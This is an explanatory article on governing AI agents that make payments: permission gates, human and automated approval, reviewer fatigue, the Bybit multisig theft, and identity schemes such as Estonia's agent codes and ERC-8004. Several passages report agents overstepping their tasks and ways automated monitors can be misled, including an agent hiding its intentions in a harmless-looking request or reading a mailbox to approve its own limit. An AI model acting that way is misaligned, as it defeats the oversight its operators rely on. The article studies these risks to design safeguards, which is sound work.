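The agent must not be able to approve a change itself. Circle confirms each change with a code sent to the email address used for the agent's session. The building firm's agent reads emailed invoices, so if the code went to the same mailbox, the agent could read it and raise its own limit. The firm would need to use a mailbox that the agent cannot open.

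*Right to History* lets an agent that delegates work pass on only part of its own authority, so an agent that may spend €300 cannot give another agent permission to spend €3,000. Only people can create new agents.

### When nobody answers

Most of these systems treat silence as a refusal. Privy, which makes wallet software, cancels a request after 72 hours by default. Lightspark allows 24 hours for a batch of payouts and seven days for a standing payment rule. *Right to History* treats silence as a refusal only if the operator has set a deadline.

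Refusal is a sensible default for the building firm's payments, because a late payment is usually easier to fix than a wrong one. It is a worse default when an agent detects an intruder at 3 a.m. and asks to disconnect a server. The firm could approve disconnection in advance, because staff can reconnect the server in the morning, and still hold any request to erase the server until a person approves it.

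The policy also has to specify what happens if one person refuses when two of three must approve. Ripple, a blockchain payments company, ends a request as soon as one user rejects it, whereas a multi-signature account counts only approvals. With such an account, if the finance manager called the timber supplier and refused the payment, the director and the owner could still sign it without knowing about the call. Making a single refusal final prevents this, and a mistaken refusal does little harm because the agent can submit a genuine invoice again.

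### Revoking permission and undoing mistakes

Lightspark lets a customer pause an agent, delete it or cancel its signing key. A paused agent cannot start anything, and its waiting requests fail even if someone approves them. The building firm could let any one approver pause the agent but require two to restart it, since a mistaken pause does much less harm than a mistaken payment.

Permission is easy to revoke when a gate holds the credentials, because the gate can stop using them. If the agent has its own copy of a password, someone has to change the password on every account that uses it. On a blockchain, cancelling a permission that a contract enforces usually takes a separate transaction, and the agent can spend the rest of its allowance until the network processes that transaction.

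None of this recovers money that has already gone. A bank may be able to recall a transfer if the firm reports the fraud quickly, but a public blockchain has no institution that can do this. Once a transfer is final, usually only whoever controls the receiving address can send the money back. Some issuers of digital currencies can freeze tokens at a given address, but a thief may already have exchanged them for something else.

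Mistakes in the gate can be just as permanent. Romandini and colleagues note that faulty logic and poor access controls in smart contracts have caused significant losses. The operator of an ordinary gate can fix its software quickly, but a smart contract can be changed only if its designers provided a way to do so. Money can also be trapped by lost keys. If an account needs three of four keys and its owners lose two, they can never move the money, which is why Safe recommends having more signers than the required number.

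The firm could reduce the risk by delaying its largest payments. After two people approved the €18,400, the contract would wait 24 hours before releasing it, and any one of the three could cancel it during that time. If the real timber supplier called that afternoon, the firm could still stop the payment. However, honest suppliers would wait a day longer for large payments.

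## Can people give meaningful permission at the speed agents work?

A permission gate is useful only if someone is free to answer its requests. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each can handle 960 in an eight-hour day without breaks. Suppose a large company runs a thousand agents that each take 200 actions a day, or 200,000 in all. If 1% of those actions are sensitive, the company needs about two reviewers. If 10% are, it needs about 21.

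The time per request matters just as much. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants took about eight seconds over each decision. The building firm's manager exposed the false invoice by phoning the supplier, which might take ten minutes. The table shows how many reviewers the large company would need.

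| Time per request | 0.1% of actions sensitive | 1% sensitive | 10% sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | Less than 1 | Less than 1 | 6 |
| 30 seconds | Less than 1 | 2 | 21 |
| 10 minutes | 4 | 42 | 417 |

The company could probably not check one action in ten carefully, but it could check one in a thousand. Whether the scheme is workable therefore depends on which operations count as sensitive. These averages also assume that requests arrive at a steady rate. If all 2,000 arrived between 9 and 11 a.m., two reviewers would answer 480 of them by 11 and the rest would wait.

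Broad definitions of what needs permission produce many requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agents. The agents worked freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needed approval to act outside it. That rule would have sent 720 actions to a person, often for ordinary network calls or simple scripts. At the same rate, the thousand agents would produce 14,400 requests a day, enough to keep 15 people busy if each request took 30 seconds.

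### How carefully people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but about 5% did when it came after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic's automated check, an AI model that evaluates each action before it runs, blocked 89% of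 the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving. Anthropic, which benefits when customers let its agents run for longer, published the result to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Still, people protecting their own files would have to be more than six times as good at spotting danger as the testers were to match the automated check.

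Yan got a less discouraging result from 113 people outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions. Some of their approvals may have been sensible. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user had not requested but many travellers might want.

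The two results probably differ partly because the tests were set up differently. Yan's requests were in plain language, and more than a third of them went beyond the task. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among many routine ones, which is closer to what the finance manager faces when false invoices are rare.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews similar problems that researchers found long before AI agents. People tend to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. They also watch less closely when a system seldom needs correcting. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators lose skill as a system does more of their work, and so are least prepared when it fails. A finance manager who no longer matches invoices with orders may forget what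 a load of timber normally costs. The paper bases its claim that AI agents have this effect partly on users' own accounts, so the evidence is weaker for agents than for older kinds of automation.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Practitioners said that how closely they checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task and the time they had. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

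Tired users also turn off permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, according to Anthropic. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. Requiring permission too often can therefore leave a firm less protected than requiring it rarely.

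### What Bybit's signers approved

Even an attentive approver depends on what the screen shows. On 21 February 2025, staff at Bybit, a crypto exchange, approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's wallets, but their approval gave thieves control of one of them. The thieves took about $1.5 billion, and the FBI (2025) holds North Korea responsible.

Bybit used Safe's multi-signature software and required at least three people to sign. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that the thieves first broke into a Safe developer's computer, then reached Safe's systems and changed the web page that Bybit's staff used. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security* reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said all the signers saw the correct address.

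The three signatures were genuine, so the smart contract accepted them and carried out the instruction. But a signature can't show that the signer knew what the data would do, so an anchored action record would have listed the theft with three valid approvals.

The signers had some chance of noticing the false transaction, because their wallets may have displayed the data they were about to sign. But Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) say in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that this data was hard to read and that the false transaction was easy to mistake for the real one. They conclude that the signers trusted the web page and did not carefully check what they were signing.

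Requiring three signatures also added less protection than it seemed to. With three independent keys, the building firm's thief had a one-in-a-million chance of holding them all. But Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) says Bybit's signers probably relied on a single interface. If a thief has a 1% chance of taking over a screen that all the signers trust, the chance of theft is 1%, however many people sign.

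### People or machines

Wang doubts that people can keep up with agents and would have machines do most of the checking. Roberts reports that Wang expects trillions of transactions and sees machines monitoring machines as the only workable option. The arithmetic supports her if people have to approve every transaction. If each approval took 30 seconds and reviewers worked 250 days a year, a trillion transactions a year would need about 4.2 million reviewers. If only one in 10,000 needed a person's approval, about 420 reviewers across all the companies involved would be enough.

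Automated review can come fairly close to that share. Of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's sample, 720 left the sandbox. An AI reviewer approved 713 of those and refused seven. The agent found a safer method after four of the refusals, and only three actions reached a person. At that rate, the trillion transactions would need about 1,250 human reviewers, and the thousand agents would send people 60 requests a day. One reviewer could answer those in half an hour at 30 seconds each, or two people could split them and spend ten minutes on each.

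But the AI reviewer makes mistakes too. When Trębacz and colleagues tested it on invented cases, it failed to refuse 9.7% of those where an agent overstepped its task. Testers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and an agent could write a harmless-looking request that hid its intentions. An early version of Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases of overstepping. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The same mistake could happen at the building firm if the manager told its agent to "sort out the timber invoice", which doesn't clearly authorise a payment to a new account.

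Wang's proposal relies instead on proof that the agent has authority for what it is doing. The Bybit theft supports Wang's doubts about human approval, but a check of authority alone would not have prevented it either, because the transaction carried every signature the contract required. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service comparing each transaction with set policies might have prevented the theft. Such a service would have checked what the transaction did as well as who had signed it.

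Vogel (2026), who heads the AI governance organisation EqualAI, takes the opposing view that some operations are too serious to leave to automated approval. Vogel's *Fortune* article, *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, calls for specific permission and safeguards before an assistant spends money, changes who can access an account or shares sensitive data. Vogel describes an investor who asked an assistant to find restaurants with free tables. The assistant booked a table, and he faced a $200 cancellation fee. A spending limit might not have prevented this if the booking itself cost nothing. Vogel's argument is stronger for private information, because nobody can take back a disclosure the way a shop may refund a purchase.

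AI developers accept part of this argument. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a reviewer that clears low-risk actions but allows high-risk ones only with enough authorization from the user. A person may also have information that no software has. An AI reviewer might well have approved the invoice because it matched a real order, but the manager called the supplier and learned the truth.

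Dangerous requests can still get through when a machine picks them out for a person to decide on. Yan tested a version of this arrangement in which a model sent participants ten of the 18 actions, including all seven that overstepped the task. Participants blocked those seven only 53.9% of the time. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the automated check.

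These results are a good reason to let machines refuse clear cases outright. They are weaker evidence about a finance manager who sees three requests a day and is protecting the firm's own money, because neither experiment tested anyone in that position. Such a person would probably do better than the testers, but how much better is unknown.

### What might make approval more careful

Clear summaries are necessary but not enough. Yan's participants all read plain descriptions, yet those asked to approve each action still let through about 40% of the overreach. A summary can also be false, like the one on the web page that Bybit's signers saw. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) favours "clear signing", in which a wallet shows people the details of what they are signing in readable form. This protects against a false web page only if the wallet produces the description from the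 data being signed.

The agent's own explanation could also talk a reviewer into a bad decision, so Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer. A gate could similarly show people the amount, the account and the user's original instruction first, and the agent's reasons only afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues go further and suggest that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

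A delay requires no extra reviewers until someone doubts a transaction. The Wilson Center says a delay on large withdrawals would have given Bybit time to review the transaction and freeze the funds. But a delay only helps if someone uses the time to look at new evidence. If the building firm waited 24 hours and nobody called the supplier, it would still lose the €18,400.

Two reviewers who each independently catch 13.6% of dangerous requests would together catch only about 25%, and matching the automated check's 89% would take about 15 people. Real reviewers would do worse if the same long queue tired them all or the same screen misled them. Trail of Bits recommends a second check on a separate, secure computer. At the building firm, the second approver could compare the account number with last year's invoices instead of reading the same request again.

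Sampling measures how well reviewers work, but it rarely stops a particular mistake. Suppose an auditor checks 100 of the large company's 2,000 approvals each day, and 20 are wrong. Each day's sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one of the 20, so the auditor would probably discover a problem within days. But the sample would miss any given bad payment 19 times out of 20, and even when it included one, the money would usually already be gone.

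Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The building firm could add 20 false invoices a month to the queue and block the gate from paying them. If the manager caught only three, the firm would know that the approvals in its log meant little. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff.

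Approving a plan seems more promising than approving each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans because the approach is poor rather than dangerous, but the higher rate suggests that they read the plans. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. Interrupting can work during a long coding task, but a bank transfer may finish before anyone reacts.

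For a weekly run of 60 invoices, the building firm's manager could review one list, with new accounts at the top. This would take ten minutes instead of the half hour needed for separate requests, and it would make four payments of €4,600 to the same supplier much easier to notice. The gate would have to block any payment that didn't match the accounts and amounts on the signed list. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, which is a mistake if nothing enforces the plan.

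Broad rules set in advance did badly in Yan's experiment. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action, though Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison is not fully randomised. The group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was waiting for an answer. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The building firm could avoid this with a stricter rule that blocks any payment to a new account until someone has called the supplier on a number already on file.

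## How would each agent be tied to an accountable person?

The building firm issued the finance manager's key, so it knows who refused the €18,400 payment. A supplier that has never dealt with the firm sees only a signature, and needs a way to trace it to someone accountable for the agent.

Outsiders often can't tell that an agent is involved. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* describes an Estonian e-resident (a foreigner with access to the country's online services) who uses Anthropic's Claude to deal with the tax office and manage bank accounts, and only occasionally enters a code himself. In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, compares such an arrangement with hiring an accountant, who files a client's taxes under her own identity. The tax office knows that she isn't the client, what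 she may do and when her authority ends, but when an agent does the same work, the tax office sees only the client.

### Four links from an action to a person

Tying an agent to an accountable person requires a chain of signed statements that connects the agent's actions to that person. The central statement is a mandate, a credential that specifies what the agent may do, for whom and until when.

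| Link | Who vouches for it | How to revoke it | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verified person or company | A state, a bank or a company register | The body that made the check withdraws it | Someone lends their identity, or the company is an empty shell |
| The mandate | The accountable person, by signing it | The signer cancels it or lets it expire | It allows too much, or nobody checks whether it still applies |
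| The agent's key | The operator, by naming the key in the mandate | The operator replaces the key and declares the old one invalid | A thief copies it |
| The signed action | The agent's key | Nobody can unsign it, though someone may be able to reverse the action | The agent acted on a false instruction |

A thief with a copy of an agent's key can sign orders that would be traced to an innocent firm. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, told ERR News that an agent needs a sign-in as secure as an ID card with PIN codes. With anything weaker, people who gave an agent all their authority would lower the security of the whole system. But a PIN protects a card because a person types it, and an agent that works overnight has to use its key with no person present. The operator can keep the key in hardware that never reveals it, and replace it often. Even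 if each key lasted only an hour, a thief could take about 830 actions in that time at the pace of the building firm's agents.

A lent identity is harder to detect because every signature is genuine. A fraudster might pay a student €200 to register an agent, much as criminals pay people for the use of their bank accounts. The chain then leads to the student, who knows nothing about the fraud and can't repay the victims. Limiting how many agents each person may register would force the fraudster to recruit more people but wouldn't expose the ones already recruited.

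A shell company creates the same problem and takes less effort to use. A company register can confirm that the company exists without showing that it has any money, and a hired director may not know what the company's agents do. A supplier could ask for the name of the person who controls the company, or for a deposit. The deposit is probably more useful for a small order, since few suppliers would pursue a stranger abroad over €500.

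### Following one order back through two agents

Suppose the firm's finance director signs a mandate that allows a purchasing agent to order materials for up to €5,000 per order until 31 December and to pass on part of this authority. The purchasing agent starts a second agent to buy screws and signs a narrower mandate for it, which has a limit of €500 and expires at 6 p.m. that day. At 3 p.m. the second agent orders €1,600 worth of screws.

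The shop's software works backwards from the order:

1. It checks the signature on the order against the second agent's key.
2. It reads the second agent's mandate and checks that the purchasing agent signed it.
3. It reads the purchasing agent's mandate and checks that the director signed it and allowed the agent to delegate.
4. It reads the credential that ties the director's key to the director and the firm, and checks who issued it.
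5. It asks whether anyone has revoked any of these credentials or keys.

All the signatures are valid, but a chain can't authorise more than its narrowest link:

limit = min(€5,000, €500) = €500

The shop should refuse the order. A shop that looked only at the director's mandate would accept it. If the purchasing agent had mistakenly written €5,000 into the second mandate, the order would pass every check. The chain would then show that the director's authority covered the order and which agent had passed that authority on, but not that anyone at the firm wanted €1,600 worth of screws.

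Taking the smallest limit in each chain doesn't cap total spending when an agent starts several others. Suppose the director allows €5,000 a day in total, and the purchasing agent starts ten agents with a daily limit of €5,000 each. Every chain looks valid, but together the agents can spend €50,000 a day. A shop that sees one chain can't know about the other nine. The purchasing agent has to divide its budget so that the ten limits add up to no more than €5,000, or every order has to go through one gate that keeps a running total.

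Revocation also has to apply to the whole chain. If the director cancels the purchasing agent's mandate at 2:55 p.m., the second agent's authority should end at the same moment. McMullen, who runs the identity company AmanTrue, asks in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* for authority that an owner can withdraw in one place and that every service then refuses at once. For this to work, a service would have to check every link before every action. A chain of four credentials and 20,000 actions a day would require 80,000 checks a day. Services could reduce the load by reusing each answer for ten minutes, but an agent could then keep acting for up to ten minutes after its owner revoked its authority.

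South, Marro and colleagues set out much of this approach in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They extend two widely used login systems. OpenID Connect lets a website accept a login from a provider such as Google, and OAuth 2.0 lets an app use part of an account without the password. One token identifies the user, another the agent, and a third states what the user has allowed the agent to do. Websites could therefore adapt software they already run, and the scheme doesn't require a blockchain. South and colleagues also propose turning instructions in ordinary language into precise access rules, though someone should check the resulting rules in case a vague instruction has produced too broad a permission.

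### What does the identifier name?

Anyone designing a register of AI agents has to decide whether each number refers to a model, one running copy of it, or the whole system that uses it. A thousand copies of a model can work for a thousand owners at once, and the company that makes the model may replace it overnight. An agent may also combine a model from one company, planning software from another and tools from several more.

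*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024), an early study, proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. It compared this to an aircraft's identifier, which picks out a particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about 747s in general. An investigator could use the identifier to find out whom to question after an incident, and anyone who noticed a fault could use it to find out who was able to shut the system down.

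Estonia's discussions start from the owner. Ilves credits the technologist Taavi Kotka with observing that one person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a single day. That person needs one extra identity to entrust to all of them, whatever software they use. In TechRadar's *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, the managing director of Estonia's e-Residency programme similarly argues that a mandate will outlast any individual model.

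| The identifier names | Useful for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A model version | Finding every system with the same fault | Which of its many users ran this agent |
| A running copy | Reconstructing one incident, stopping one faulty agent | Continuity, since a copy may exist for only minutes |
| A mandate, or the person behind it | Finding out who gave the authority, and withdrawing it | Which copy or model made the mistake |

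The mandate matters most for accountability, because models aren't parties to contracts and copies disappear. But an investigator also needs to know which model and which copy acted. If 50 copies share one key and one of them orders €1,600 worth of screws, the signature can't show which copy placed the order. The operator can give each copy its own short-lived key under the same mandate and record the model version with each action.

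A mandate that outlasts a model can also leave an agent with the same authority after its behaviour has changed. If the provider updates the model on Tuesday night, the agent that the finance director tested on Monday may act differently on Wednesday. The director could restrict the mandate to one version, but the agent would then stop at every update until someone signed again. The building firm might accept those interruptions for payments but not for drafting emails.

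When several companies supply an agent's parts, the operator should sign the mandate, because it chose to put the agent to work. A list of components should name the other companies. Without that list, the trail would lead only to the building firm, even if a supplier's faulty tool had misread every invoice.

### Estonia's agent codes

Every Estonian resident has an 11-digit personal code, which state registers, banks and pharmacies use to find that person's records. The code isn't secret and appears on invoices and class lists. According to Ilves, a thief can't do anything with the code alone, because logging in also takes an ID card or phone and its PINs. The same system lets people act for one another. Ilves counts more than 190 permissions for tax and customs reporting alone.

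The Estonian Government's statement *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (17 June 2026) announced that Prime Minister Kristen Michal had backed his AI advisory board's proposal for "AI ID codes". An owner could restrict an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, or drawing up payments within a financial limit. The agreement was in principle, and there was no law or technical design yet.

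Michal caused confusion by calling Estonia's planned code an "AI personal identification code" in a post reproduced in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). A Bloomberg headline said that Estonia would grant bots legal rights, and the attorney Peeter P. Mõtsküla answered that agents "need collars, not passports". Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, has since clarified that agents won't get their own identities, and that people will register an additional code for themselves to show when a machine is acting for them. In ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*, Anni Lehari, who leads a related state project, goes further, calling the original announcement a communications tactic.

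In August, Ilves, speaking in a personal capacity, described the design then under discussion. A person, and perhaps a company, would receive a second code that started with 9 and was kept in a separate register. The owner would attach mandates to the code and could use it for one agent or many.

The bill that ministries received in October was narrower. Registration would be voluntary and at first open only to private individuals, with one agent each. A central database would show which agent acted for whom. Äripäev's *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026) reports that the government allowed 12 days for consultation. No ministry approved the bill by the deadline. Cybernetica submitted 11 pages of criticism, calling the text contradictory and saying it would be dangerous to adopt it as it stood. The IT industry association also opposed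 that version, though its president, Ats Albre, thinks the government is moving in the right direction. He wants certainty that the person an agent acts for remains ultimately responsible.

The cabinet approved a bill on 12 November. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the bill would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an agent code. According to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026), the purpose is to clearly distinguish a person's actions from an agent's and to ensure that the agent's actions are safe, controllable and linked to a particular person.

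| Question | Position |
|---|---|
| Should the state support agent codes? | Yes, agreed in principle on 17 June 2026 |
| Is there a law? | The cabinet approved a bill on 12 November, but parliament must pass it |
| Who could register? | Private individuals, one agent each, under the October plan |
| Could companies register, or people with several agents? | Not at first, and the minister wants to see how the first stage works |
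| How would an agent log in or sign? | Undecided in October |
| How would public services check its authority? | A separate project, Aruait, is studying this until April 2028 |

Under the October plan, the building firm couldn't have registered its agent. The finance director could have registered one privately, but the chain would then have linked the firm's payments to the director's personal code and left out the firm.

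Voluntary registration also weakens the stated purpose. A service that saw a code would know that a machine was acting, but it could not assume that a person was present when there was no code, because the e-resident could keep letting Claude use his own login. That assumption would be justified only if the service could detect unregistered agents or make it much harder for them to use a personal login.

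Vahtras defends passing the law first by saying that legal changes often delay new technology. She says the state can drop the plan at little cost if the technical group finds that agents can't have their own means of signing in. That is a fair answer to the charge of waste, but it doesn't answer Ansper, because an agent's code without a strong key behind it is only a number that anyone could quote. Meelis Kull, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Tartu, considers the codes sensible because they could help establish whom an agent acts for. He adds that identifying an agent doesn't prevent mistakes and that owners must be able to revoke its authority.

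### Aruait

The agent code concerns the user's side, where someone grants authority. Public services also have to check that authority, and the Estonian Information System Authority is working on this in a project called Aruait, or Reason Reserve. The project has a budget of €1 million and runs from May 2026 to April 2028, according to the authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*. It will work out how a service can identify whom an agent represents, what information the service needs about the people responsible, and which technical standards suit the task. It will then test one complete public service, which has yet to be announced.

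Aruait treats reading information, taking an action and signing as separate permissions. The building firm's agent might be allowed to fetch the documents for a building permit but not to submit the application. Even if it were allowed to submit the application, it might have to wait for the director's signature. Owners must also be able to withdraw a permission and prevent further actions under it.

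The architecture is still undecided because the task is so large. Lehari told ERR News that Estonia has about 800 direct public services, but no overview of how AI could work within them and no secure way to allow it. The budget comes to €1,250 per service, so Aruait can write common rules and test them once, but the agencies would have to do most of the building.

### Credentials without a central register

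Decentralised identifiers are meant for parties that may have no state register in common, such as a building firm in one country and a supplier in another. The holder creates the identifier without asking a registrar, and it leads to a short file containing the holder's public keys. Other parties then make signed statements about the holder, known as verifiable credentials. The World Wide Web Consortium, the web's standards body, has published standards for both.

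The firm could create an identifier under its own web domain. Its chamber of commerce would sign a credential stating that the identifier belongs to the firm, and the firm would sign a mandate for the agent's identifier. The supplier could check both signatures without contacting the firm.

The identifier alone doesn't show who is behind it, because anyone can create a thousand identifiers in a minute. All the accountability comes from the chamber's credential, and the supplier has to decide whether to trust the chamber.

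An issuer can revoke credentials by publishing a list with one bit for each, set to 1 if the credential is no longer valid. A list for 131,072 credentials takes up only 16 kilobytes. The supplier downloads the whole list, so the chamber doesn't learn which company the supplier is checking. However, the supplier won't see any revocations made since its last download.

The file of keys can sit on an ordinary web server or on a blockchain. The one advantage of a blockchain here is that it preserves old keys. An auditor who checks an order from ten years ago needs to know which key was valid on that day, and the firm's website may no longer exist. But a log with several outside witnesses could preserve the same history.

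### Agentbound Tokens

*Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (2025) by Chaffer, who also led the work on ETHOS, proposes giving the identity to the agent itself. Each agent would have an Agentbound Token, a permanent digital birth certificate that it can't transfer. The token would also hold the agent's reputation, which would rise with good performance and fade without it. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum, also gives each agent its own token.

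To do risky work, an agent would lock its tokens as a deposit. A trading agent might lock tokens to get live stock exchange data, and would lose part of the deposit if it manipulated the market. Repeated misconduct would lead to a temporary ban, and serious misconduct would lead to revocation. Panels of humans and well-rated AI agents would settle disputes, and human validators would review contested penalties. Chaffer calls the framework "purely theoretical".

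A deposit can deter fraud only if it is large enough. An operator who keeps what the agent steals and risks only the deposit will lose money on average if

deposit > gain ÷ chance of a penalty

The deposit would have to exceed €36,800 to deter a fraud worth €18,400 if the chance of a penalty were 50%. Few small firms would lock up that much to let an agent pay invoices. The operator could also abandon a penalized agent and start another, although the new one would have no reputation.

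The more basic problem is that Chaffer's proposal ties the token to an agent but doesn't set out a link to an accountable person. In one example, a logistics agent rents out its safety-certified token to a delivery fleet and "retains liability" for how the fleet behaves. If the fleet caused an accident, the victims could recover no more than the deposit. Tokens could still be a useful supplement if a credential also named the operator.

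### Proof of personhood

Some services need only confirm that a human is behind an agent. Proof of personhood can show this without revealing who the person is. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, scans people's irises to make sure each person registers only once. Other systems rely on government documents or on existing members vouching for new ones.

In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues set two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can trace what that person does with it, even if the issuer and the services cooperate. A common method is to give each person a secret number and calculate a different pseudonym for each service:

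pseudonym = H(secret, name of the service)

A zero-knowledge proof shows that the secret belongs to someone on the issuer's list. The person would have the same pseudonym on every visit to a forum, so the forum could limit each person to three agents and keep out anyone it had banned. The same person would have an unrelated pseudonym at a shop, and the two sites couldn't link the pseudonyms.

Such a proof might help enforce a California law. From 1 January 2027, AI agents can't request public records in their own right, according to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026). A natural person may still use an agent to request records, as long as the number and frequency of requests fit ordinary human participation. A public agency could use the proof to check that a human is behind each request, and count requests per pseudonym, without learning anyone's name.

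Proof of personhood can't prevent people from lending or selling their credentials, and secrecy makes this harder to detect. Proof of personhood also does little for the timber supplier, who would know that a person owed the money but not which person.

### Traceable or pseudonymous?

Putting a name on every agent's actions would make wrongdoers easier to find, but it would also identify everyone else who uses an agent, including people looking for a divorce lawyer, comparing treatments for an illness or sending documents to a journalist. If every website recorded the same agent code, any two of them could combine their records about the agent's user. Estonia's personal code makes public services convenient because every register uses the same number, which allows records to be linked in this way.

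Many services don't need the accountable person's name. In TechRadar, the head of e-Residency says private companies need to know whether a person or a machine performed an operation, so they can apply suitable controls. A credential could supply that information as a yes or no. McMullen likewise argues that a system should be able to check one fact, such as whether an agent has authority, without copying the record behind it. A state could also issue different numbers for different purposes. Austria's digital administration already derives a separate personal number for each sector of government, which makes records difficult to match across sectors.

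A compromise is to hide the accountable person's name until a court orders its release. In the simplest version, a registrar records which person is behind each pseudonym, much as a vehicle registry records who owns each number plate. But the registrar, or an intruder in its systems, could look people up without a court order.

Group signatures, which the cryptographers David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, can make it harder for a corrupt official to identify an agent's owner. Every registered owner belongs to a group, and an agent's signature shows only that some member authorised it. An opening key reveals which one. The group's founders can divide that key among, say, a court, a data protection authority and three civil organisations, so that any three of the five have to cooperate to identify an owner.

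The design still depends on who holds the shares. A government that controls three of the five can identify anyone, and if the shares leak, every past signature may lose its anonymity. A foreign victim may have no court that the holders will obey. A court order can also take weeks, while a stolen payment moves on within minutes. If a fraudster has paid a student to register, opening the signature will identify the student rather than the fraudster.

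How much identification an agent should have to provide therefore depends on how much the other party could lose. A shop that is paid €64 in advance for screws has little reason to ask for a name. A supplier that delivers €18,400 of timber on credit should know which company it is dealing with before the lorry leaves, because if it can only get the name through a court, it may be too late to recover the money.

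## What happened when agents were registered on public blockchains?

A supplier can already look up an agent in a public register before sending a lorry. ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, went live on 29 January 2026. Singh (2026), in a guide for the blockchain company Alchemy, says people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote the standard. The first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), was meant to let agents from different organisations find and deal with each other when neither has a reason to trust the other.

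The standard has three registries, each a smart contract. The identity registry gives every agent a number, and the reputation registry collects ratings from clients. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as running the job again or verifying a zero-knowledge proof. It is meant for high-stakes tasks, but in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no deployment of it on the three blockchains they studied.

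| Registry | On the blockchain | Usually only linked |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number, its owner's address, a payment address, a link to a file | Name, description, services |
| Reputation | The reviewer's address, a score, two labels, whether the reviewer withdrew it | Details of the task, any proof of payment |
| Validation (not deployed on the chains studied) | The validator's address and verdict | The work and the evidence |

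Suppose the building firm registers its invoice agent. The firm pays a small fee and receives a token, numbered 4,127, at its blockchain address. The entry links to a file on the firm's website that describes the agent. A supplier who looks up the number can see which address owns the token, but the registry doesn't check who controls that address, so a fraudster could register another agent under the firm's name. The firm could also rewrite the file on its website without leaving a trace on the blockchain. Most entries on BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain launched by the crypto exchange Binance, put the whole file inside the link, so it can't be changed without a trace.

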